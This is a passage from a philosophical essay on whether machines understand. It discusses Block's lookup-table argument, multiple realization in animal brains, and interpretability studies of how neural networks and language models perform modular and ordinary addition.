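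Block gave a similar example from chess. A man plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He repeats the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then plays the second's answer against the first, and so on. He appears to be a genius, but he is only copying the grandmasters' moves.

However, authorship cannot be the whole explanation. In a footnote, Block imagined the same machine coming into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers. He thought it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would be just as elementary. The accidental machine would still pass the test, which is a problem for a behaviourist who says the test was detecting the programmers' intelligence.

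### Could the table understand after all?

A behaviourist can instead accept that the table understands. Block quoted the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot which behaved in all the ways essential to a language speaker would have as good a claim as a person to know what words mean, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Shieber explained the view's appeal by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. Peter can fake a cold, because having a cold means having a germ, and he can cough without one. But if Pietro has just talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is faking his fluency. If understanding is like fluency, giving the right answers is enough.

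Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, give a small example of the same dispute. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of real measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION calculates *d* = ½*gt*² and gets only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. The imaginary Dr Benchmark thinks performance is at least part of understanding, so he says LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because its internal structure represents how distance depends on time.

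A behaviourist can disagree with Dr Benchmark. EQUATION can answer questions about times that are not in the table, while LOOK-UP cannot, so a test of generalization favours EQUATION without examining either system's mechanism. But this works only if the table has gaps. Block's tree has none, because the programmers have included replies to everything a judge could say within the hour.

Block's case against the complete table rests on a judgment that the machine is stupid rather than on a theory of intelligence. He said that it lacks "richness" of information processing, perhaps because it applies no general principles of learning or problem solving, and admitted that he could not say much more. In his defence, he argued that we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive, even if we had no better one. This is a fair reply to people who already think the machine is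 stupid, but it will not persuade those who disagree. They must accept, though, that a system can understand levers even if its entries about seesaws are all unrelated to one another.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This argument requires a flaw in the machine's conversation. One possible flaw is that the machine cannot discuss events that took place after the programmers finished. Block answered that a castaway who has missed the last 25 years of news can still be intelligent. Another possible flaw is that the machine stops working when the hour is over. But the programmers could have prepared for a longer test, and no human could pass one that lasted 500 years.

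### The same outputs from a different organization

Functionalists can deny that the lookup table understands without giving up functionalism, because they define causal roles partly by relations among internal states. Two systems are *input-output equivalent* if they always produce the same outputs from the same series of inputs. They are *functionally equivalent*, at a chosen level of detail, if their internal states also correspond and affect one another in the same ways. Functional equivalence guarantees input-output equivalence, but the reverse is not true.

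Block's ten-cent Coke machine illustrates the difference. Its second state amounts to "five cents paid". Suppose an engineer replaces the mechanism with a table that lists every series of up to ten coins and what should come out after each. The table has 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries, and customers notice no difference for the first ten coins. But separate entries for "nickel", "dime, nickel", "nickel, dime, nickel" and every other series that leaves five cents in credit have replaced the single state. Altering that state so that a dime no longer produced change would have made every customer who inserted a dime while in credit lose a nickel, whereas altering one entry in the table affects only a customer who inserts exactly that series of coins.

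A defender of the table could group all the entries that leave five cents in credit and call the group one state, so that the table would seem to have the right organization after all. This grouping resembles the long lists joined by "or" that Fodor rejected. It is also less convincing for a mind than for a Coke machine, because a mind has many states at once. Ruth has one belief about the child's weight and another about the distance, and either could change without the other. The conversation machine has only its current place in the tree at any moment. A functionalist who wants to exclude it should therefore require separate states that combine to produce an answer, and should not accept just any grouping of entries as a state.

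This requirement concerns the inside of a system, but it is not chauvinistic, because it does not specify neurons, the human algorithm or directions in activation space. Block made the same point about psychologism, which requires only that intelligent behaviour not come from certain kinds of processing. Psychologism therefore does not exclude his Martians, whose processing differs from ours.

Barman and colleagues say that different mechanisms might produce understanding. This multiple realizability is a good reason not to insist on the human mechanism, but it does not imply that any mechanism with the right outputs will do. In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) is open-minded about what intelligence might be made of and allows that it could be quite alien to ours. But he thinks that how a system carries out a task matters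 to whether it understands, so he objects to a group of Microsoft researchers who found "sparks" of general intelligence in the language model GPT-4 by studying only its responses.

The reasons for rejecting the lookup table do not apply to every unfamiliar mechanism. Block also imagined a computer that works out what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and another that simulates your neurons. He suggested that neither would really be thinking. Functionalists have much less reason to agree with him here than about the table, since a sufficiently detailed simulation of your neurons could preserve the causal relations among their states. Shieber reports that Block later said his remarks about such simulations went too far.

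### Why people compare language models to tables

Simple arithmetic shows that language models are not lookup tables. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 items. A model with a trillion (10¹²) weights can predict what follows any of them, but it has too few weights to store a separate entry for each, so it must calculate most of its predictions from something more compact. We could in principle list all the model's possible inputs and outputs in a table, but we could do the same for Ruth's possible inputs and outputs over an hour.

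Studies of the internals of networks support this conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz note that a network typically becomes simpler inside when it moves from memorized examples to a general procedure, as the modular-addition network did. Millière and Buckner (2024) likewise hold in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that memorization alone cannot explain everything language models do.

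The comparison persists partly because an older kind of language model was close to a table. An *n*-gram model counts how often each word follows a given series of words, such as how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a". Beckmann and Queloz reject the view that today's models do much the same on a vastly larger scale and are therefore real-world approximations of Block's machine. But they accept that the models detect such word sequences and can reproduce passages of their training text word for word.

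Memorized answers can also inflate test scores. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4's training data included solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest. GPT-4 scored far below its reported results on problems that were not in the data. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so when one produces a clever pun, we may wonder whether a person thought of it first.

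## Do brains show that one mental ability can have many mechanisms?

Putnam's hungry octopus can illustrate the claim that hunger *could* have different realizers in different creatures, or the stronger claim that it *does*. Philosophers often call the first claim "multiple realizability" and the second "multiple realization". Martians and imaginary robots are relevant only to the first, so we need real animals or machines to show that multiple realization happens.

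Critics need only a possible counterexample to support the chauvinism charge against a constitutive requirement, but to support it against a practical test, they need real systems that get the ability by different means.

Real cases also bear on what is possible, because people can imagine things that are impossible. Someone who knew no chemistry could imagine water without hydrogen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro hold that claims about possible minds need evidence too, and that the best evidence would be many actual cases of multiple realization, but they doubt that there are many.

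### The lobster's stomach

Some of the most precise evidence comes from the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that drives stomach muscles in a steady rhythm. Pacemaker cells fire a burst that inhibits two kinds of follower cells, LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, the followers rebound with their own bursts, LP first and then PY.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely the properties of these cells and their connections must be set for the rhythm to come out right. They simulated a simplified circuit with one pacemaker, one LP cell, one PY cell and seven synapses, the junctions through which one cell affects another. They had 5 versions of the pacemaker, 5 of LP and 6 of PY. Four of the synapses could have 5 different strengths and the other three could have 6, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to override the receiving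 cell's own activity. This gives

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

circuits, and they ran them all.

To decide which circuits worked, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 real lobsters, such as the length of a cycle, which averaged 1.5 seconds. A circuit passed if all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Only 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2%, but they varied widely. All 150 combinations of cells could produce the rhythm with suitable synapses, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the range. The researchers then picked 633 circuits that matched one chosen rhythm to within 10% on every feature. Even in groups with rhythms this similar, most of the synapses covered the full range.

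The synapse from LP to PY was the exception. On a scale that went up to 100 nanosiemens, it was stronger than 3 in only 0.1% of the circuits that passed. A test that required this synapse to be 3 nanosiemens or less would therefore wrongly fail about one good circuit in a thousand, but requiring one particular strength for any of the other six synapses would wrongly fail a great many.

These results come from models, so they are better evidence of what lobsters could do than of what they actually do. Prinz and colleagues left out two types of cell. They also point out that a real circuit has to keep working while various chemicals change its properties, which might rule out many of the combinations. *Models Wagging the Dog* (Nowotny and Rabinovich) critically examines whether real circuits vary this much and whether a database of models is a good way to find out. There is some direct evidence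 of variation, since electrical currents measured in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) also cites experiments which indicate that neurons adjust themselves to keep their activity near a target.

A stomach rhythm is not a mental ability, however, and the circuits that produced it differed mainly in quantitative details. They had the same three cells and, apart from synapses whose strength was set to zero, the same wiring. So they shared a functional organization at a coarse level of description.

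### Owls, crows and bees

Barn owls and mammals both work out where a sound comes from partly by comparing when it reaches each ear. On the standard account of the owl, nerve fibres of different lengths delay the signals from the two ears, and each cell in a row responds most when its two signals arrive together. The position of the most active cell indicates the direction of the sound. In gerbils and guinea pigs, many of the cells that compare these arrival times respond most to delays longer than the animal's small head can produce, so they can't indicate direction in the same way. Many researchers think that these animals instead compare the overall activity of two large groups of cells, one on each side of the brain, though researchers still dispute how far this holds for other mammals. If this account of gerbils is right, owls and gerbils do the same job with different algorithms, as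 Ruth and Ines do.

Some crows have abilities closer to understanding, such as making tools and solving problems that take several steps. Mammals rely for such tasks on the neocortex, a sheet of cells mostly arranged in six layers. Birds have no neocortex, and much of the corresponding part of their brains consists of clusters of cells. A criterion of understanding that required a neocortex would exclude crows whatever they could do. But the forebrains of birds and mammals have a common origin and share some of their wiring, so they may be organized the same way at a coarser level.

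Whether a mental ability has one mechanism or many can also depend on the level of detail examined. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as an example of multiple realization, because people's memories depend on the hippocampus and bees' memories on their mushroom bodies, which are very different structures. But in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice, the same chain of molecular signals helps turn short-term memories into lasting ones. When experimenters alter one protein in the chain, the animals keep their short-term memory but can't make it last. The philosopher John Bickle concludes that this part of memory has a single realizer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ken Aizawa's reply that the proteins themselves differ between species, as do the DNA sequences that code for them.

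### Coarse minds and fine brains

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) argue that neuroscientists work as if multiple realization were rare. For his maps of the cortex in the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann compared 55 mammal species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded across species. In the 1980s, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin drew on lesion studies in monkeys to distinguish a visual pathway for what an object is from one for where it is, and researchers later applied the distinction to people. Brain-imaging studies average results from many people, and these averages should show very little if each person's brain did the task in a different place.

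Critics reply that much of this evidence comes from the wrong comparisons. Monkeys and people have similar visual areas because they inherited them from a common ancestor. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to the 1999 article, argues that the relevant evidence comes from similar traits that evolved independently. Owls and gerbils are a better comparison, since each lineage probably evolved its own ability to compare when a sound reaches each ear. Carrie Figdor adds that imaging studies of a single task sometimes find different areas active in different people, or in the same person on different occasions.

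Bechtel and Mundale also argue that multiple realization seems common because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Putnam counted a person and an octopus as both hungry, ignoring differences in what they want to eat and how they look for food, but he treated any difference in their brain chemistry as a difference in brain state. If we describe minds and brains at the same level of detail, each mental state has one realizer. The person and the octopus may share both a mental state and a brain state under coarse descriptions, and they share neither under fine ones.

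We can apply this to Ruth and Ines. If we say only that both understand levers, we should describe their mechanisms just as coarsely, and described that way, the mechanisms are the same. If we mention that Ruth multiplies, we should also mention that she is thinking about products while Ines is thinking about ratios, so their mental states differ too.

It isn't always clear what the same grain would be, since nobody has a common scale for detail in minds and detail in brains. But if Bechtel and Mundale are right, an examiner who says that Ines doesn't understand levers because she never multiplies is making the mismatch they object to, pairing a coarse mental term, "understands levers", with a fine description of a mechanism. Their argument undermines Putnam's evidence, but it also gives us a reason to reject any criterion that requires one particular algorithm for understanding a whole subject.

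### Shapiro's corkscrews

In a 2000 paper, Shapiro denied that a steel waiter's corkscrew and an otherwise identical aluminium one are different realizations of a corkscrew. Both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork, and any other difference between them is as irrelevant to that job as a difference in colour.

Another device pushes a hollow needle through the cork and pumps in air until the cork pops out. It differs from the steel corkscrew in the properties that remove corks, so advice about turning the screw or positioning the lever is useless to someone with an air pump. The only generalization that covers both devices is that each can open a bottle, and Shapiro calls generalizations of this kind "numbingly dull". A science that groups things to discover laws about them has little reason to put these two in one group.

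Shapiro poses a dilemma for anyone who claims to have found multiple realization. If the supposed realizers have the same relevant properties, they are not different realizers, but if those properties differ, they may not be the same kind of thing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Carl Gillett objects that Shapiro looks only at properties of the whole corkscrew. Scientists often explain a whole's properties by the properties of its parts, and the atoms of steel and aluminium make a corkscrew rigid in different ways. So the two metals may be different realizers of rigidity even if they are not different realizers of a corkscrew. Aizawa points out that one difference can make up for another, as happens in the lobster circuits. The strength of a synapse matters to the rhythm, since most combinations fail, but a change elsewhere can compensate for a change in that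 strength. Circuits that differ in relevant ways can therefore produce almost exactly the same rhythm.

How damaging the dilemma is for understanding depends on how much we can predict about a system from knowing that it understands. If a student understands levers, her teacher can expect her to cope with crowbars and wheelbarrows, and to see that moving the pivot changes the answer, whether the student thinks like Ruth or like Ines. These generalizations are not dull, but a language model might share fewer of them. If it answered seesaw questions correctly but failed when someone replaced the children with sacks of flour, a teacher who relied on her experience of students would make bad predictions about it. That would be a reason to doubt that the model and the students have the same ability, separate from any doubt about whether they have the same mechanism.

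### Polger and Shapiro's conditions

Polger and Shapiro turned these doubts into an explicit standard in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They also set it out in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), a post for the American Philosophical Association. Things of types A and B are different realizers of one kind if:

1. one system of classification puts them in the same kind;
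2. another system puts them in different kinds;
3. the factors that separate them in the second system are among those that group them together in the first;
4. the differences between them in the second system are distinct from the ordinary variation within the kind in the first.

A digital watch and an analogue watch meet all four conditions. Both are watches, but a jeweller would repair them differently because they keep time by different mechanisms. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length do not meet the conditions, because watches of the same kind normally vary in that way. An hourglass and a watch also fail, because they are not similar enough.

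A famous proposed example of one ability with two mechanisms doesn't meet this standard. Experimenters rewired ferrets early in development so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but they did worse on visual tests than normal ferrets, so the difference in their brains came with a difference in their sight. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that the rewired area developed some of the anatomy typical of visual cortex. To the extent that the ferrets saw normally, their brains may have become more normal too.

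Other cases are less clear. In 2012 Shapiro and Polger denied that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects were an example of multiple realization, but in 2016 they accepted it. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that their fourth condition would probably exclude many systems that keep working when their parts change, a robustness that biologists find important. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* accepts their standard as useful but argues that more biological cases meet it than they suggest. Polger and Shapiro expect that some psychological kinds are identical to neural kinds and others have several realizers.

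The lobster circuits are a borderline case. Their synapses help to produce the rhythm and can differ without changing it, so the third and fourth conditions seem to hold. But it is unclear whether neuroscientists would classify the circuits as different kinds or as one kind with adjustable settings.

### Neural networks as realizers

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, call artificial neural networks the most plausible examples so far of alternative realizers of human abilities such as recognizing speech and processing language. Part of their evidence is that researchers have reconstructed the grammatical structure of sentences from the internal states of language models, and this structure seems to help cause the models' grammatical behaviour.

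McGrath and Russin think that artificial neural networks expose a limit of Bechtel and Mundale's approach. A person and a monkey can share a brain area, but a network has no anatomy to compare with theirs. To say that it has a prefrontal cortex, we would have to define "prefrontal cortex" as anything that carries out functions such as planning and self-control. We could then identify planning with activity in that area, but the area could be made of neurons or silicon. The brain-state theory would survive only by making its "brain states" as abstract as Putnam's functional states.

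Their main target is an inference made by people on both sides, that if an ability can have many realizers, we learn nothing about it by studying one of them. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could at best implement the symbol systems that psychologists already studied, so psychologists could ignore them. Bechtel and Mundale reasoned in the opposite direction, arguing that mental states are probably not multiply realized because neuroscience has taught psychologists a great deal.

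McGrath and Russin use chess to show that this assumption is false. People can play with plastic pieces, on a screen or with coconuts in the sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. But if the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, someone who doesn't know the rules has a good clue that they move in the same way. Similarly, a circuit in a language model may help researchers learn what the model's ability consists of, even if another model could have the same ability without that circuit.

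McGrath and Russin acknowledge that nobody can yet show conclusively that a particular network realizes a human ability. By Polger and Shapiro's standard, the person and the network must belong to the same psychological kind as well as behave alike. Whether they do is disputed in the case of understanding, so someone who denies that language models understand will not accept them as proof that understanding has more than one realizer. Narrower abilities, such as adding numbers, make better test cases because people can more easily agree that a network has them.

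### If multiple realization is rare

If Polger and Shapiro are right that few mental abilities have more than one realizer in nature, the claim that understanding *could* have other realizers would lose some support, and its defenders would have to rely more on the comparison with computers. A web browser runs on many kinds of hardware, so if thinking is computation, perhaps thoughts can too. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023), Polger and Shapiro suspect that this comparison explains why most philosophers still accept multiple realization after fifty years of objections. They reply that we can describe almost anything as if it were computing. For example, digestion turns an input, undigested food, into an output, digested food, but that is a poor reason to call the stomach a computer.

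This reply is stronger for hunger or pain than for understanding levers. A simulated stomach doesn't digest food, but a computer that multiplies 20 by 3 really does get 60. Understanding levers takes more than multiplication, as the spreadsheet example showed, and Searle would say that no amount of computation is enough. But anyone who thinks that understanding means grasping and using connections can object to requiring neurons without finding many examples among animals.

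Rarity would matter more for practical tests. If nearly all animals with some ability used the same mechanism, a test for that mechanism would seldom be wrong about an animal, but it could still be wrong about a language model. Animals share ancestors and much of their molecular machinery, which limits how far their mechanisms can differ. Language models share neither with them, so even a complete survey of brains would give us little evidence about how many ways there are to build a machine with the same ability.

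The critics' case also doesn't support requiring a particular algorithm or a particular format, such as directions in activation space. The similarities Bechtel and Mundale find between species are coarse ones, in what brain areas do and how they connect. At best, they support a criterion at the level of functional organization, where the chauvinism charge was already weakest. The charge is still mostly intact against more detailed criteria, but an objector needs examples of trained networks that have the same ability by different means to show that these criteria would misclassify real models.

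## Do neural networks solve the same problem in different ways?

Arithmetic is the best place to look for such examples because researchers have traced how small networks do it from input to output. They usually study modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 when the modulus is 12.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 7 comes after 6. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

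During roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network, like Karl, memorized the answers, and it did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call "grokking". Inside the network, a general procedure formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, and the network then lost its memorized answers. The training method penalized large weights, and the general procedure needed smaller weights than memorization did. Networks trained without this penalty or something similar did not make the jump.

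The general procedure, which later researchers named the Clock, has three steps:

1. Place both numbers on a circle.
2. Add their angles.
3. Give each possible answer a score that is highest when its own angle matches the total.

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The total is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with the school identities

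cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

For 270° and 150° these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The score for a candidate answer *c* is the cosine of the angle between *c* and the total, so the right answer scores 1.

If the 113 numbers were arranged in order around one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to distinguish reliably. The network therefore used five circles, on which consecutive numbers were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5. The next number up scores 0.71 on the first circle and less than zero on the other four, for a total of about −2.

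Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Each circle corresponds to a frequency, the rate at which the network's activity rises and falls as the input number increases. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its error rose sharply. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others at once cut the error by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network with formulas built from sines and cosines, and its accuracy stayed the same.

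### Adding by averaging

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59, but disabled attention in some of them. Attention lets a transformer vary how much of each input it passes on, and the Clock relies on it to multiply cosines and sines. Without it, the networks always weighted both numbers equally. They still learned to add, apparently by a different procedure, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the rim.

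The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. For 9 and 5, at 270° and 150°, the midpoint lies in the direction 210°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, which is 2 o'clock again. Doubling also works for pairs on either side of 12 o'clock. The angles of 11 o'clock (330°) and 1 o'clock (30°) average to 180°, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 0°. Doubling either 180° or 0° gives 12 o'clock.

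The two procedures give a candidate answer *c* different scores. If *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers, then

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. For 9 and 5, which are 120° apart, this distance is 0.5.

For 9 + 3 the factor is zero. The two numbers are at 270° and 90°, directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction to double. The midpoints of 7 and 1 and of 8 and 2 are also at the centre, although the three pairs have different sums (12, 8 and 10). The Clock still gives the right answer for 9 + 3, because 270° + 90° is 360°, or 12 o'clock.

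A network that uses the Pizza algorithm therefore needs several circles, but on a 12-hour clock even several are not enough. Any circle that separates 12 from 6 also puts 9 and 3 opposite each other. If each hour moves 60° instead of 30°, for example, 9 and 3 both land on 180° and doubling gives 0°, but 12 and 6 share that position. An odd modulus such as 59 avoids the problem because no two numbers are exactly opposite. On the three main circles of one network that Zhong and colleagues examined, consecutive numbers were 17, 3 and 44 places apart. Numbers that differ by 26 are 177° apart on the first circle, where their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre. On the other two they are 116° and 140° apart, with midpoints 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre, so these circles can supply the answer.

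Experiments on the network fit this explanation. With only one circle left, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its errors depended on how far apart the two numbers were. With three circles, it got more than 90% right. A network with normal attention got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on that distance.

Zhong and colleagues also varied attention between fully off and fully on. As they increased it, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and some seemed to use both at once. Many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned to add perfectly arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along a line or on more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left how these networks add for later study.

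If this account is right, it provides an example that supports the objection. If we tested whether a network can do modular addition by checking whether it multiplies sines and cosines, the Pizza networks would fail, even though they add just as accurately as the networks that pass.

### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two realizations of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about identifying a number from its remainders. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, we can identify an hour by its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. For example, 9 + 5 = 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the hour must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, and 2 is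 the only one of those four hours that does the same.

This doesn't work for 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues think that networks use approximate lists instead. Each unit in the first layer is active for numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Numbers that are close on one circle are usually far apart on another, so the overlap between the lists identifies the answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks matched this. When the modulus was 66, which has factors, the networks tended to use circles that give exact remainders. The researchers compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that use the same search method but store their data differently.

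Zhong and colleagues could accept all this and still say that the networks add in two ways. Two procedures that share a strategy can be one algorithm or two, depending on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm. The same is true of Ruth's and Ines's methods.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, and it differs from Zhong's in more than wording. They say that networks with normal attention average points too. They examined one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the combined activity of all the units that share a frequency formed the same filled disc, with over 99% of its variation in two dimensions. They also trained hundreds of their own networks, and the designs with and without normal attention were almost indistinguishable. They conclude that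 the Clock, one half of the best-known pair of realizers, is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

They also found a network design that receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their positions together. Its activity forms the surface of a doughnut, which records where both numbers are, while the disc records only their midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the two shapes as one family because flattening the doughnut in the right way produces the disc. But on the doughnut, 9 and 3 occupy a different point from 8 and 2, so a network of this design does not share the Pizza's trouble with opposite numbers. The researchers' "universal" mechanism thus includes two versions that fail on different sums if we leave each only one circle.

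### Rival accounts of the same network

Researchers disagree about how a single kind of network multiplies permutations. A permutation of five objects is one of the 120 ways to arrange them, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one and then the other. In the version of the task described in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. The remaining 8,640 pairs contain familiar permutations in new combinations, so a network can get them right only by learning how permutations combine.

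Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix (a square grid of numbers), multiply the two matrices, and find the permutation whose matrix matches the result. This extends the Clock, since a rotation can be written as a simple matrix.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. On their account, each unit checks one partial fact about the result, such as whether object 5 ends up in first place. The unit adds a number for the first permutation to a number for the second, and the sum is zero exactly when the fact is true. Five objects and five places give 25 such facts, which together identify the permutation. Other units check different facts, such as whether producing the result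 takes an odd or even number of swaps.

Stander and colleagues removed every unit that did not fit their account, and 126 of their 128 networks were as accurate as before. They also predicted that units would work better if they responded equally to positive and negative totals, because on their account what matters is whether the two numbers cancel out. Units in these networks normally respond only to positive totals. When the researchers made them respond equally to both, the error fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

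Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had found real properties of the units but neither had explained how the units work together. They proposed an account that includes both properties, and tested it by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every pair. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half, and many of these departed from the account in some way.

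The original dispute is poor evidence of multiple realization because two descriptions of the same network do not make two mechanisms. The half of the networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain are more promising, since some of them may multiply permutations in another way. But they do not count as examples of a different realizer until someone explains how they work. Whether inspecting a network can single out one description as correct is a separate question.

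Networks can also look more different than they are. Researchers had found that networks trained on modular addition use a few frequencies, while networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this contrast to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. In multiplication modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which include every number from 1 to 6 once. To multiply 2 by 6, we can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. This matches the ordinary product, 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. If we place the numbers around a six-hour clock in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, multiplication becomes addition of hours. When the numbers are ordered by exponent in this way, the multiplication networks also use only a few frequencies.

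### How language models add

Arithmetic looks less tidy in a language model, which is trained to do more than add. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, works out 36 + 59. The model uses two routes at the same time. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

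This method is unusual but sound. For 36 + 59, if the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, the nearest number that ends in 5. The answer is right whenever the last digit is right and the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. The method is related to the remainder method, because the last digit of a number is its remainder on division by 10. Its weak point is the estimate, which must be proportionally more accurate for larger sums. An error of 4 is about 4% of 36 + 59, but for two six-digit numbers the estimate would have to be accurate to within a few parts in a million.

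Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a looser method in several other language models, including Llama 3. Individual units respond to simple patterns in a problem, such as a result within a certain range, and each unit makes the answers that fit its pattern somewhat more likely. The right answer usually gets the most support overall. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb, and regard it as neither a general algorithm nor memorization.

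### Which of these count as grasping addition?

On the working definition, a system grasps addition only if it connects its cases with one another and can use those connections in new cases. The network of Nanda and colleagues failed this test while it was still memorizing. It later passed, at least for addition modulo 113, because it used the same few circles for every pair. The Pizza networks pass for the same reason. They get every sum right, so averaging where another network might rotate is no reason to think they grasp addition less well. There is reason to think this of a Pizza network with a single circle, because it makes errors whenever two numbers are nearly opposite on that circle.

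These networks still understand very little. Each performs one operation on 113 or 59 symbols and cannot use it to count apples or tell the time. They are much like the spreadsheet that calculates where a child should sit on a seesaw, so whatever we decide about the spreadsheet also applies to them, whichever procedure they use.

The lookup in Claude 3.5 Haiku's route to 95 does not show that the model cannot add. The model appears to have stored the last digit of 6 + 9 instead of working it out, but most people have memorized it too. There are only 100 pairs of digits, and a child who has learned them by heart can use them in sums of any length. Block's conversation machine had only stored answers, whereas Haiku uses a stored fact as one step in a procedure that works for many sums. The model's inaccurate description of its method does not show that it cannot add either, only that it lacks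 a further kind of understanding, of how it adds, which people can also lack.

The bag of heuristics is the hardest case. Each rule covers many sums, so the model connects cases to some extent. But no single part corresponds to adding, and we should expect errors on sums where few rules apply or where they support different answers. Such a model has a partial grasp of addition, which improves as its rules cover more sums and agree more often. A large enough collection of rules might still do as well as the school method. Ruling that out in advance because the rules are many and untidy would be the kind of chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

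### Evidence that networks converge

The opposite view is that networks trained on similar problems develop similar internal structure. Interpretability researchers call this the universality hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) defend a broad version in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They compared models by checking which items each one treats as similar. An image model and a language model agree, for example, if the first places pictures of a cat and a dog close together and the second does the same with the matching captions. They found that larger and more capable models agree more, even when one was trained on images and the other on text. They suggest that all such models are converging on a shared representation of the world that produced their data, although the agreement they measured was far from complete.

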